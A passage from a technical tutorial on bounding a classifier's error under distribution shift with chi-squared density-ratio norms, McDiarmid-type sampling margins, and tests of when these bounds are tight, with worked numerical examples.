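A sample of 10,000 inputs from Q would contain about 100 members of the group, so an analyst might well notice it. But the group's contribution to κ² depends on how rare it is under P. A probability of one in a billion would add 100,000 instead of 100, and a probability of zero would make κ infinite. The reference sample would almost certainly look the same in all these cases. When a group doesn't appear in that sample, the analyst can put an upper limit on its probability under P, but an upper limit on κ requires a lower limit on that probability.

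Common checks on the estimated ratio don't detect the problem either. The Pennsylvania lecture treats a classifier accuracy near 50% as a sign of a small shift if the classifier is flexible enough. But if only the group changes between P and Q, the best possible classifier is right just 50.5% of the time, even though κ is about 10. An estimator that sets w to 1 for the group would also score well on Liu and Guo's measure of error, because the mistake adds only 0.0049.

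If the group were added to the running example and the classifier got all of it wrong, the error under Q would be 0.99 × 0.076 + 0.01 = 0.085. The bound based on the three known kinds was 0.0767, so it would be false. With squared error, which has no upper limit, the error under Q could exceed the bound by much more.

General results confirm that more careful estimation can't solve this. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) proves that no estimator of KL divergence is consistent over all pairs of discrete distributions. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016) report in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* that the worst-case squared error is infinite even with two possible outcomes, unless the ratio is bounded. This is because a tiny change in P can change the divergence enormously while barely changing the samples, which is also true for χ².

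Han and colleagues find that if w never exceeds u and there are S possible outcomes, estimating χ² reliably takes many more than u² samples from Q and many more samples from P than the larger of u³ and S·u²/ln S. For u = 100 and S = 1,000, that larger quantity is about 1.4 million. The bound w ≤ 100 alone implies that κ is at most 10.

It is also hard to prove from samples that a shift is large. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a theorem, based on work by David McAllester and Karl Stratos, that any lower bound on KL divergence computed from n samples is almost always at most ln n if it holds with high confidence for all distributions. With 10,000 samples, that limit is 9.2, so a low bound can't distinguish a moderate shift from an enormous one. McAllester and Stratos prove related limits in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*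 (2018).

### Using a summary of the input

Small shifts accumulate across dimensions, because κ² for independent inputs is the product of their individual κ² values. Suppose each of 1,000 independent, normally distributed inputs moves by 0.1 standard deviations. For any single input, κ is 1.005, which most monitoring would not flag. For all of them together, d² is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 and κ is exp(5) ≈ 148. For a classifier with the 0-1 error from the running example, the centred bound on the change in error rate is then more than 33, although an error rate can't exceed 1.

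Estimation also gets harder as the dimension grows. Under Kitazawa's smoothness conditions, the error of the estimated ratio shrinks no faster than n^(−1/k) in k dimensions, so halving it in 50 dimensions would take about 10¹⁵ times as much data. The lower bound on the root-mean-square error also grows exponentially with the KL divergence. In experiments with five-dimensional data, Kitazawa raised the KL divergence from 1 to 14. The average absolute error grew only mildly, but the root-mean-square error, the one that matters for κ, grew much faster.

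The usual remedy is to replace the input x with a low-dimensional summary s(x) and compute the ratio for the summary. If the model's error in the 1,000-input example depended on only ten inputs, those ten would be a sufficient summary. Their κ would be exp(0.05) ≈ 1.05, and the bound on the change in error would fall from over 33 to 0.073.

As with the groups in the previous section, this works only if the average error at each value of the summary is the same under P and Q. A continuous summary such as the model's confidence score fails this condition if, for example, the model is right 90% of the time at a confidence of 0.9 under P but only 70% under Q. The ratio of the scores then won't account for part of the rise in error. A small κ for the summary doesn't show that the condition holds, because discarding information can lower κ but never raise it.

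Knowledge of how the data arise can provide better grounds for the condition. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, divide the variables into three sets. The distribution of Z stays fixed, the distribution of W given Z may change, and the remaining variables V keep the same distribution given W and Z. Under these assumptions, everything except the change in W cancels from the density ratio:

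w = Q(W|Z) / P(W|Z)

One example is a diagnostic model used in a hospital where clinicians start ordering a test more or less often while the patient population stays the same. W records only whether the clinician ordered the test. If the rate falls from 50% to 30% for every type of patient, χ² is 0.2²/0.25 = 0.16 and κ is 1.08, even if the records contain thousands of other variables. If the rates differ between patients, χ² is the average of this formula over patients. It is infinite if some patients never get the test under P but sometimes get it under Q.

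This approach relies heavily on the assumption that V doesn't change otherwise. The assumption would fail if, say, the new hospital also used a different laboratory whose results ran higher. Unlabelled data can reveal a change in the laboratory results, but not a change in the labels. Subbaswamy and colleagues also warn that reweighting a data set can't assess a model's performance in situations absent from it. Data from an emergency department, for example, can't show how a model would perform in an intensive care unit.

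### Assuming a ceiling, or reporting the largest tolerated shift

When neither a closed form nor a mixture argument applies, a certificate needs an assumed upper bound, or budget, on χ². One way to choose the budget is to fix a summary in advance, compute χ² between past months of data, and take the largest value. This assumes that next month will be no more unusual than the worst month on record, and the certificate should state that assumption.

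It is often easier to choose an acceptable error than an acceptable χ². Setting the centred bound equal to an error limit τ and solving for χ² gives the largest shift for which the bound still guarantees the limit:

χ² = (τ − mean)² / variance

where the mean and variance are those of g under P. For τ = 0.10 in the running example, the numerator is 0.046² = 0.002116. Dividing by the variance of 0-1 mistakes, 0.0511, gives 0.041. Dividing by the variance of the group error rates, 0.0070, gives 0.30.

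The actual shift has a χ² of 0.074, so it passes under the group calculation but not under the 0-1 calculation. The true error is 0.076, which is within the limit. The group calculation is valid only if the error rates within groups stay fixed.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) address the same inverse question with KL divergence in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*. They define a system's stability as the KL divergence from P of the smallest shift that raises its average cost to a threshold y. This equals the largest value of λy − ln E_P[exp(λR)] over all λ, where R is the cost. This shift multiplies the density of P by a factor proportional to exp(λR), so the cases with the highest cost gain the most weight. They note that Gupta and Rothenhäusler's s-value is a similar measure for statistical conclusions.

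Subbaswamy and colleagues instead fix the size of the shift and calculate the worst average loss over any subpopulation that makes up a chosen share of the data. Fixing the share caps w at its reciprocal. To get the largest tolerated ratio from their measure, we can find the smallest share for which the worst average loss is still within the limit. In the running example with group rates, that share is 42.5%, so the largest tolerated ratio is 1/0.425 = 2.35.

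| Measure of shift | Tolerated, 0-1 mistakes | Tolerated, group rates | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | 0.041 | 0.30 | 0.074 |
| KL divergence (Namkoong and colleagues) | 0.017 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Largest value of w (Subbaswamy and colleagues, turned around) | 1.85 | 2.35 | 2 |

All three measures reject the actual shift when g is the 0-1 mistake and accept it when g is the group rate, so in this example the choice of g matters more than the choice of divergence. The χ² version is convenient because it requires only a mean and a variance. The largest ratio is probably the easiest to explain to a non-specialist, since it corresponds to a statement like "no subpopulation larger than 42.5% has an error above 10%".

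Namkoong and colleagues also tested whether a stability measure helps choose between models. They trained two classifiers on 2015 data to predict whether people use healthcare resources. The classifiers' accuracy was nearly identical on new data from 2015 but differed sharply in later years. In this problem and a queueing problem, the designs the measure ranked most stable kept performing well under a range of real and simulated shifts.

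The χ² formula can be too cautious for large error limits. The shift that reaches the tolerance has w = 1 + t(g − mean), where t is (τ − mean) divided by the variance. For τ = 0.10 with group rates, this gives shares of 0.54, 0.29 and 0.16 for the common, uncommon and rare inputs, and an error of exactly 0.10. For τ above about 0.26, the formula would give common inputs a negative share, which is impossible, so the true tolerance is larger than the formula's value. *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (2026) derives the exact answer for finite lists of outcomes. This answer changes form at critical shift sizes, beyond which the calculation uses only the outcomes that still have positive probability.

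These tolerances use the exact mean and variance under P. If we estimate them from a finite sample, underestimating either one by chance makes the tolerated shift look larger than it is.

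## Adding the margin for finite samples

A sampling margin covers the risk that a finite sample makes a model look better than it is. McDiarmid's inequality gives such a margin for almost any statistic, provided the samples are independent and there is a limit on how much changing any one of them can change the result. The distribution they come from can be unknown.

### McDiarmid's inequality

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent samples and let f be a number calculated from them. Suppose that replacing the i-th sample, while the others stay the same, changes f by at most cᵢ. Colin McDiarmid's inequality of 1989 is that, for every t > 0,

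Pr(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σcᵢ²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability δ and solving for t gives the margin:

t = √(Σcᵢ² · ln(1/δ) / 2)

The same bound applies to the probability that f falls below its expectation by t or more. Adding the bounds for the two directions gives a two-sided bound, with a factor of 2 in front of the exponential. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) lists both the one-sided and two-sided forms, but an upper bound on error needs only one direction.

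The standard proof reveals the samples one at a time:

1. Let Vᵢ be the change in the expected value of f on learning Xᵢ, when X₁ to Xᵢ₋₁ are already known. These changes add up to f − E[f].
2. Given the earlier samples, Vᵢ averages zero and lies in an interval of length at most cᵢ. This step uses independence, because learning Xᵢ then changes nothing about the later samples.
3. By a lemma of Wassily Hoeffding, a variable V with mean zero in an interval of length c satisfies E[exp(λV)] ≤ exp(λ²c²/8). Combining the n steps gives E[exp(λ(f − E[f]))] ≤ exp(λ²Σcᵢ²/8).
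4. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative variable reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. So the probability that f − E[f] ≥ t is at most exp(−λt + λ²Σcᵢ²/8). Choosing λ = 4t/Σcᵢ² gives the result.

A sequence like V₁, …, Vₙ, in which each term has mean zero given the past, is called a martingale difference sequence. Kontorovich and Raginsky (2016) use the same decomposition to prove more general results in *Concentration of Measure without Independence*. They also note that the constant 2 in McDiarmid's exponent is the best possible.

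The constant cᵢ is the full length of the interval. It is easily mistaken for the largest distance from the mean, which can make it too small by a factor of two and halve the margin in a certificate. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) defines cᵢ as the distance from the mean in its martingale step but keeps the same exponent, which makes the inequality false. A fair bet that wins or loses 1 has a payoff above 0.99 half the time, but the misstated inequality would limit that probability to about 14%.

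Another proof treats concentration as a problem of distribution shift. Esposito, Vandenbroucque and Gastpar (2026), in *Distribution-Dependent Improvements of McDiarmid's Inequality via Rényi Divergence*, recall its main step, which compares the distribution μ of the whole sample with any other distribution ν that has a density with respect to μ:

|E_ν[f] − E_μ[f]| ≤ √(Σcᵢ² · KL(ν‖μ) / 2)

This inequality has the same form as the centred bound, with KL divergence in place of χ² and the cᵢ in place of the variance. The logarithm of E_μ[exp(λ(f − E_μ[f]))] equals the largest value, over all ν, of λ(E_ν[f] − E_μ[f]) − KL(ν‖μ). Substituting the inequality shows that this value is at most λ²Σcᵢ²/8, as in step 3, and the rest of the proof is the same.

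### Plain averages and other statistics

Replacing one sample changes the average of n losses between 0 and 1 by at most 1/n, so Σcᵢ² is 1/n and the tail bound is exp(−2nt²). Comparing the two statements in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) confirms that this is Hoeffding's inequality. With n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln 20/4,000) = 0.027.

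If each score lies between 0 and 1, the difference between two models' scores lies between −1 and 1. Replacing one of k inputs can therefore change the average difference by at most 2/k, and the tail bound is exp(−kt²/2).

Hoeffding's inequality is enough for both of these. McDiarmid's is needed when the statistic isn't an average of independent terms, such as AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) gives AUC a separate bound because it is a non-linear statistic, and *Learning with Multiclass AUC* (2021) uses bounded differences to analyse a multiclass version.

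The sample AUC averages over all pairs of one positive and one negative, and these pairs overlap. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, replacing a positive changes the result by at most 1/n₊, and replacing a negative changes it by at most 1/n₋. So Σcᵢ² = 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, and the rarer class largely determines the margin. For 2,000 transactions of which 20 are fraudulent, the margin is 0.275, ten times the margin for a plain average. Distribution shift is also worse for AUC because the density ratio applies to pairs, so its κ² is the product of the κ² values for the two classes.

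*On the benefits of output sparsity for multi-label classification* (2017) also applies McDiarmid's inequality, to the largest gap between true error and sample error over a class of models. With losses between 0 and 1, replacing one sample changes every model's sample error by at most 1/n, so it changes the largest gap by at most 1/n too. The margin is again 0.027 for 2,000 samples, however many models the class contains. But the margin only limits how far the gap rises above its expected value, which is usually larger for larger classes.

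Retraining makes the margin harder to calculate, because replacing one training example changes both the model and its average loss. If the replacement changes the model's loss on any input by at most β, the gap between the model's true error and its training error changes by at most 2β + 1/n. When β is 1/n, each cᵢ is 3/n and the margin is three times as wide as for a fixed model. If β shrinks no faster than 1/√n, the margin doesn't shrink with more data.

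Some training algorithms occasionally produce a very different result when a single example changes, so no useful β exists. *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (2013) covers these cases with an extension of McDiarmid's inequality for changes that are usually but not always small. A related extension by Richard Combes, restated in *Quality control in sublinear time* (2025), requires bounded differences only on a high-probability set of samples.

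### Predicting the average on future inputs

The margin has two uses in bounds on distribution shift. In the first, an analyst already has a limit on g under P and wants to predict the average of g over a batch of future inputs from Q. The margin then depends on the size of that batch. In the second, the analyst has a sample from P and wants to certify the expected error under Q, so the margin depends on the size of the sample from P.

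Xu and Wu's deviation lemma is a prediction. It adds the margin for k independent inputs from Q to the uncentred bound on the difference between the old model m and the new model M:

Pr(average of m − M ≥ κ·√E_P[(m − M)²] + ε) ≤ exp(−kε²/2)

The factor of 2 on the right-hand side in Xu and Wu is unnecessary because the statement covers only one direction. For a root mean square difference of 0.05, κ = 1.5, k = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit on the average difference is 0.075 + 0.077 = 0.152. With the factor of 2, the margin would be 0.086 instead of 0.077.

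The lemma treats the new model M as fixed, but in practice M may not exist yet, and retraining may involve random choices. Xu and Wu's main theorem therefore assumes that the expected distance between the models is at most D, and that the distance exceeds D + ℓν with probability at most exp(−ℓ²/2). Here ν measures how much the distance varies between retrainings. They derive the second condition from a sub-Gaussian assumption, which has to apply to the distance minus its expectation. Their definition applies it to the distance itself, which would force the two models to be identical.

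The average difference then exceeds κ(D + ℓν) + ε with probability at most exp(−kε²/2) + exp(−ℓ²/2), again without the extra factor. With D = 0.05, ν = 0.01 and the 5% failure probability split equally between the two terms, the limit becomes 0.116 + 0.086 = 0.202.

The margin can be halved without using more samples or lowering the confidence. The derivation of the uncentred bound shows that it also limits the Q-average of |m − M|. Since |m − M| lies between 0 and 1, while m − M can range from −1 to 1, changing one input changes the average of |m − M| by at most 1/k. The average of m − M never exceeds the average of |m − M|, so the tail bound improves to exp(−2kε²). The two limits above fall from 0.152 to 0.114 and from 0.202 to 0.159.

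This can change the conclusion about a counterfactual explanation. Suppose the old model's average score over the inputs sampled around the explanation is 0.80. Xu and Wu subtract an allowance for the distance between these inputs and the explanation, based on how quickly the new model's score can vary. If the allowance is 0.10 and the limit on the difference is 0.202, the new model's score is at least 0.498, just short of the 0.5 needed for a favourable decision. If the limit is 0.159, the score is at least 0.541, so the explanation remains valid.

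For one kind of retraining, theory bounds the distance between the models. Xu and Wu consider gradient descent that processes one example at a time on a convex loss, where the last r examples differ between the old and new training sets. The difference between the models' outputs is then at most a constant times the sum of the last r step sizes. This retraining is deterministic, so ν is zero and the term with ℓ disappears.

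### Certifying the error from reference samples

A certificate for the running example starts with 2,000 labelled samples from P, a classifier chosen before anyone looked at them, and an observed error of 0.054. As before, χ² is known to be 0.0743. At δ = 0.05 the calculation has three steps:

1. The error under P is at most 0.054 + 0.027 = 0.081.
2. The variance of 0-1 mistakes is p(1 − p), where p is the error under P. It increases with p up to one half, so it is at most 0.081 × 0.919 ≈ 0.075. The same event guarantees both limits, so step 2 uses up no further failure probability.
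3. By the centred bound, the error under Q is at most 0.081 + 0.2726 × 0.273 = 0.156.

The certificate is correct but about twice the true error of 0.076. The 95% confidence level means that, over repeated draws of the reference sample, at most one in twenty would produce a certificate below the true error. Lowering the failure probability δ raises the certificate only slightly, because the margin depends on δ only through √ln(1/δ). At δ = 0.001 the certificate rises to 0.176.

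For 0-1 mistakes, a Chernoff bound gives a smaller margin. Esposito and colleagues point out that McDiarmid's inequality depends only on the constants cᵢ and ignores the distribution of the samples. Mistakes are rare for a good classifier, so their average varies much less than the worst case allows. The Chernoff bound on the error under P is the largest p for which

n · [q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))] ≤ ln(1/δ)

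where q is the observed error. The table compares the two methods for the same observed error of 0.054.

| Reference samples | Limit under P, McDiarmid | Certificate, McDiarmid | Limit under P, Chernoff | Certificate, Chernoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.109 | 0.194 | 0.082 | 0.157 |
| 2,000 | 0.081 | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.136 |
| 20,000 | 0.063 | 0.129 | 0.058 | 0.122 |
| Unlimited | 0.054 | 0.116 | 0.054 | 0.116 |

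The Chernoff bound with 500 samples gives about as good a certificate as McDiarmid's inequality with 2,000. But neither certificate can fall below 0.116, because the remaining excess comes from the centred bound, not from sampling. The main contribution of Esposito and colleagues is a bound based on Rényi divergence for sums of other bounded variables, where an exact Chernoff calculation may not be available.

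The three steps also work for any other loss between 0 and 1, because the variance of such a loss is at most μ(1 − μ), where μ is its mean. If the variance is much smaller than that, bounding it separately can give a better certificate. The sample variance isn't a plain average, but replacing one sample changes it by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality applies. Suppose the average loss is 0.054 and the sample variance is 0.007. With a failure probability of 0.025 for each bound, both margins are 0.030, which is more than four times the sample variance. The certificate is then 0.137, which is lower than the 0.156 from the three steps but well above the 0.077 it would be if the sample mean and variance were exact.

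This is also why averaging within groups helps less when the error rates are estimated from samples than it did when they were known. Only about 100 of the 2,000 reference samples are rare inputs, so the margin on their error rate is 0.12, and dividing the failure probability among the three groups makes it larger.

A certificate limits the expected error under Q, but the error rate on an actual batch can be higher. To bound the error rate on the next 1,000 inputs, the analyst adds a margin for the batch to the certificate. If each has a failure probability of 0.025, the certificate is 0.160 and the margin is 0.043, so the batch's error rate is at most 0.203 with probability at least 0.95. If the limit on χ² can also fail, its failure probability must be added to the other two.

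### Choosing the model on the same sample

The calculation above is invalid if anyone used the reference sample to train or select the model. A model that has memorised the sample has an observed error of zero, whatever its true error.

When a model is chosen from N candidates, including discarded ones, a union bound restores the guarantee. The probability that any of the N limits fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(N/δ). *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) uses this argument for a parameter chosen from a finite set on the same data. If the classifier in the running example was the best of 100 on the reference sample, the certificate rises from 0.156 to 0.178.

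The number of models enters the margin only through a logarithm, so covering a finite list adds little to it. Training, however, chooses from an infinite class, which requires a bound on the expected largest gap between estimated and true error over the class. This bound often uses the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its models can fit random signs. Keeping a separate sample for the certificate is usually simpler. The groups need the same precaution, because the measured variance between them is unreliable if someone chose them after seeing where the mistakes were.

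### Dependent samples

Suppose the 2,000 reference samples are medical images from 100 patients, with 20 images each. Images of the same patient resemble one another, so they aren't independent. If the patients are independent, McDiarmid's inequality still applies with each patient as a single sample. Replacing a patient changes 20 images and moves the average by at most 1/100, so the margin grows from 0.027 to 0.122, and the certificate from 0.156 to 0.280.

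Often the data can't be divided into independent groups this way, for instance when they form a time series. Kontorovich and Raginsky extend the martingale proof to this case by limiting how much a change in one sample can affect the expected contribution of the later ones. A matrix of these influences replaces the list of cᵢ, and the bound reduces to McDiarmid's when the samples are independent.

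Esposito and Mondelli instead calculate as if the samples were independent and then pay for the dependence with a density-ratio norm. Let J be the actual joint distribution of the samples and I the distribution they would have if they were independent, with each sample's own distribution unchanged. In the L2 case, their theorem follows from applying the uncentred bound to an indicator of the event that f is at least t away from its expectation:

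Pr_J(event) ≤ κ(J, I) · √Pr_I(event) ≤ κ(J, I) · √2 · exp(−t²/Σcᵢ²)

Here κ(J, I) is the L2 norm of the density ratio of J to I. Using an L^α norm with larger α brings the exponent closer to McDiarmid's but also increases the norm in front. The theorem uses the expectation of f under I. For a plain average, this is the same as the expectation under J, but for a statistic such as AUC, the two can differ.

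Dependence between samples can widen the margin considerably, because the norm tends to grow exponentially with the number of samples. Suppose the samples form a Markov chain, and the distribution of each sample given the previous one has a ratio norm of up to 1.05 relative to its overall distribution. For 2,000 samples, the upper bound on κ(J, I) is 1.05^1999, and the two-sided margin at δ = 0.05 is 0.225. Even with unlimited data, the margin stays above √(ln 1.05) ≈ 0.221. Esposito and Mondelli acknowledge that their bound is trivial below this threshold.

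The martingale method gives a better margin for chains whose dependence on the starting point fades quickly. In the version that Esposito and Mondelli use for comparison, the margin is 0.121 if the distributions of the next sample, given any two values of the current one, are at most 0.5 apart in total variation. That margin does shrink to zero with more data. Esposito and Mondelli's theorem has the advantage of requiring only absolute continuity, so it also covers processes whose dependence on the past never fades, such as a simple random walk. Its bound also decays faster for large deviations.

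### Unbounded losses

If the loss has no upper limit, replacing one sample can change the average by any amount, so no finite cᵢ exists. Birrell (2025), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Stochastic Optimization of Unbounded Objectives*, replaces each constant cᵢ with a function hᵢ of the old value, the new value and the later samples. The function may be unbounded, but large values must be rare enough that

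E[cosh(λhᵢ)] ≤ exp(ξᵢ(λ))

for some known function ξᵢ and a range of λ. The probability of a deviation of t or more in one direction is then at most exp(−(λt − Σξᵢ(λ))), for the best λ in that range.

For example, suppose a regression model's errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and f is the average squared error over n samples. Replacing an error x with y changes f by |x² − y²|/n, and ξᵢ(λ) = −½·ln(1 − 4λ²/n²) for λ below n/2. With 2,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.11, compared with 0.052 from a normal approximation to the average.

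Part of the difference comes from the proof, which gives a worse constant than McDiarmid's. If the hᵢ are constants cᵢ, the exponent is a quarter of McDiarmid's, so the margin is twice as wide. The method is therefore worth using only when the loss is unbounded. It also requires a justified ξᵢ, and a sample gives little information about the extreme values that determine it.

A later paper, *A Generalized McDiarmid Inequality* (Birrell, 2026), handles losses that depend on both data and artificial noise, as in the training of some image generators. The effect of changing the noise can depend on the data point and need not have an upper limit. Drawing more noise for each data point reduces the part of the margin due to noise, but only more data can reduce the rest.

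A certificate needs much weaker assumptions than a prediction here, because the two depend on opposite tails. A certificate fails if the observed average loss is too far below its expectation, and non-negative losses can't produce extremely low values. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, prove a general inequality for this situation. For the average of n identically distributed, non-negative losses, it recovers a result by Gholamali Aminian:

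Pr(E[g] − average ≥ t) ≤ exp(−n·t² / (2·E[g²]))

For 0-1 loss, E[g²] is the error rate, and solving for it in the running example gives a limit of 0.068 under P, almost as tight as the Chernoff bound's 0.067. The same argument does not work for predicting the average loss on a future batch, because that prediction fails if the average is too high, and a single extreme loss can cause that.

For an unbounded loss, E[g²] is unknown, so the analyst has to assume a ceiling on it. The uncentred bound is then κ times the square root of that ceiling, which requires no reference sample, and a sample can only tighten it. Eshima and colleagues also cover losses with infinite variance, for which the probability still falls exponentially. But the centred bound requires a finite variance under P, so for those losses a reliable estimate of the mean isn't enough for a certificate.

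### When labels from Q are available

With enough labelled samples from Q, κ is unnecessary. The average error on m such samples, plus a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), bounds the error under Q directly. This works even if no density ratio exists or the error rates within groups have changed.

The number of labels needed is often modest. If the observed error under Q is 0.076, about 235 labels give a limit of 0.156, the same as the certificate from 2,000 reference samples. About 960 labels give 0.116, and the centred bound for 0-1 mistakes cannot go below that with any number of reference samples. A team that can get a few hundred labels from Q should usually do so. The ratio norm is most useful before deployment, when there is nothing from Q to label, and in applications where labels arrive late.

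## Testing whether the bound is tight

When a certificate is too high to be useful, the remedy depends on whether the bound behind it is tight, meaning that some shift or model that meets the stated conditions attains it. Lowering a tight bound requires more information about the shift or the model. If the bound isn't tight, a better calculation from the same information may be enough. The bound on the expected error and the sampling margin need separate tests.

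### Equality in the uncentred bound

The uncentred bound, E_Q[g] ≤ κ · √E_P[g²], comes from two inequalities. The first replaces g with |g|, which loses nothing only if g is never negative where Q has probability. The second is Cauchy–Schwarz, which loses nothing only if w is proportional to |g|. So equality requires a non-negative g and

w = g / E_P[g]

For a given model, this fixes both the size and the shape of the shift, because κ must equal the root mean square of g divided by its mean. For 0-1 mistakes with error e, w is 1/e on the mistakes and 0 elsewhere, so κ is 1/√e and the model gets everything under Q wrong. With e = 0.054, κ is 4.30. With the group error rates, κ is 1.84, and the shares of common, uncommon and rare inputs are 26%, 37% and 37%. The running example has a κ of 1.0365, so no shift of that size attains the uncentred bound in either case.

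The answer changes if the shift is given and the model can vary, as in Xu and Wu's problem, where a new model M replaces an old model m. Suppose the two models' scores differ by 0.03 in root mean square and the shift is the one in the running example. If M scores common, uncommon and rare inputs lower by 0.025, 0.035 and 0.058, the differences are proportional to w. The average difference under Q is then 0.031, which equals the bound. So the uncentred bound can't be improved using only κ and the root mean square difference.

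### Equality in the centred bound

The centred bound loses nothing when w − 1 is a positive multiple of g minus its mean. The size of the shift determines the multiple:

w = 1 + √χ² · (g − mean)/sd

Here the mean and the standard deviation (sd) are those of g under P. This function always averages to 1 and always has variance χ², so it is a valid density ratio as long as it is never negative. Its smallest value occurs where g is smallest, which gives the condition

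χ² ≤ variance / (mean − smallest g)²

When g is 0-1 mistakes, its smallest value is 0, and the right-hand side is e(1 − e)/e² = (1 − e)/e. The upward bound is therefore exact for every χ² up to (1 − e)/e, where the worst-case error reaches e + (1 − e) = 1. Beyond that, the formula exceeds 1 and the true worst case stays at 1. For e = 0.054 the threshold is 17.5, more than 200 times the χ² in the running example.

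*DORO* (2021), a paper on training models to withstand both distribution shift and outliers, gives a similar condition for non-negative losses. Its χ² includes a factor of ½, but in the notation used here the condition is that χ² is at most the variance divided by the squared mean. For 0-1 mistakes, this limit is again (1 − e)/e. The condition is stricter than necessary for losses whose smallest value is above zero. With the group error rates, for example, it allows χ² only up to 2.39, although the formula remains exact up to 6.02.

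The bound is so easily exact for 0-1 mistakes because g takes only two values, which makes any function of g a straight line in g. Nishiyama (2020) notes more generally, in *A Tight Lower Bound for the Hellinger Distance with Given Means*, that pairs of distributions on the same two points attain the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound. For the same reason, the χ² of the mistakes alone, 0.0095, gave the true change of 0.022 earlier.

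At the running example's χ² of 0.0743, the shift that attains the 0-1 bound makes every mistake 2.14 times as frequent. If each input has one correct label and the model is deterministic, a covariate shift can do this by making the inputs that the model gets wrong more common. If the mistakes within each kind of input come from noise in the labels, only a concept shift can do it. In that case, the 0-1 bound is tight for shifts in inputs and labels together, but loose for covariate shift.

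Even a tight bound can fail to show which model to prefer. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove that for 0-1 loss, the worst-case error over a divergence ball rises with the ordinary error until it reaches 1. Ranking classifiers by worst-case error therefore gives the same order as ranking them by ordinary error. Two classifiers with a 5.4% error get the same bound even if one makes nearly all its mistakes on a small group and the other makes them evenly across groups. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the very wide range of shifts the ball allows, and recommend adding assumptions about the structure of the shift. Using group error rates is one way to do that.

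### Shifts of the same size with different effects

In the running example, the group error rates have a standard deviation of 0.0835, which gives a bound of 0.0767 on the error under Q. The equality formula gives density ratios of 0.889, 1.085 and 2.130 for the three groups. Multiplying these by the groups' shares under P gives the worst-case distribution Q*. The table compares Q* with three other distributions that have the same χ² of 0.0743, up to rounding.

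| Distribution | Common | Uncommon | Rare | Error | Correlation of w and g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q* (worst case) | 0.622 | 0.271 | 0.107 | 0.0767 | 1 |
| Q (the example) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.076 | 0.97 |
| Q′ | 0.798 | 0.134 | 0.068 | 0.054 | 0 |
| Q reversed | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.032 | −0.97 |

Q′ has more rare inputs than P, which raises the error, but it also replaces many uncommon inputs with common ones, which lowers the error by the same amount. A monitor that tracked only κ would give the same reading for all four.

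The last column accounts for the whole difference, because the change in error is a covariance:

E_Q[g] − E_P[g] = correlation(w, g) · √χ² · sd

The centred bound replaces the correlation between w and g with 1. When g is the error rate of each group, the correlation in the example is 0.97, so the bound is nearly exact. When g records individual mistakes as 0 or 1, the correlation is only 0.36, because most of the variation in g is then within groups, where w is constant.

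Neither κ nor the standard deviation tells us anything about this correlation. Estimating it requires the values of w and g on the same inputs, and anyone who has both can estimate the error under Q directly by importance weighting, which a later section covers.

### The same test on a sample

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, work out when the formula is exact for a finite sample. They consider every way of reweighting n observed losses within a limit on χ² and look for the highest weighted average. Their divergence also has the factor of ½, and their limit of ρ/n corresponds to χ² = 2ρ/n here. The highest average is exactly

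sample mean + √(χ² · sample variance)

if √χ² times the distance from the sample mean down to the smallest loss is at most the sample standard deviation. This is the earlier condition with sample quantities in place of the true ones. When the condition fails, the formula is still an upper bound, and it exceeds the exact value by at most M·χ², where M is the range of the losses. In their notation this correction is 2Mρ/n.

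The correction is useful only for small shifts. With the group rates, M is 0.38 and M·χ² is 0.028, which is more than the 0.0227 that the formula adds to the mean, so the general result alone does not show that the worst case rises at all. A direct, one-line check of the condition shows that the formula is exact.

Duchi and Namkoong need to consider only small shifts because they use the χ² ball to cover sampling error, with a radius that shrinks as n grows. Setting ρ = ln 20 for a 5% failure probability and n = 2,000 gives χ² = 0.003. Up to constants, the sampling error in 2,000 observations is therefore comparable to a distribution shift about 25 times smaller than the one in the running example. This use of the ball is easy to confuse with using it to cover an actual change in the data, but a radius that shrinks as n grows gives no protection against such a change.

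The same condition appears in *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which chooses among a language model's candidate responses when human raters disagree. Its lower limit on average satisfaction under a shift in the mix of raters is mean − √ρ · sd, where ρ is the χ² used here. The limit is exact if no rating exceeds mean + sd/√ρ. Otherwise the true worst case is higher, so the formula is cautious.

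Outliers far above the mean can break the condition, not outliers far below it as Zou and colleagues suggest. Suppose nine raters give a 3 and one gives a 5. The formula is exact only up to ρ = 0.11, because a larger shift would require a negative weight on the 5. If the tenth rater gives a 1 instead, the formula is exact up to ρ = 9, where all the weight is on the 1.

For an upper limit on error, the condition instead fails when some inputs have errors far below the mean. This rarely happens with a good classifier, because its mean error is close to zero and nothing can be far below it. The condition fails more easily for lower limits, because the extreme values are above the mean. For 0-1 loss, the formula for the lowest possible error is exact only up to χ² = e/(1 − e), which is 0.057 in the running example. The actual χ² is 0.0743, which is why the lower limit came out negative earlier.

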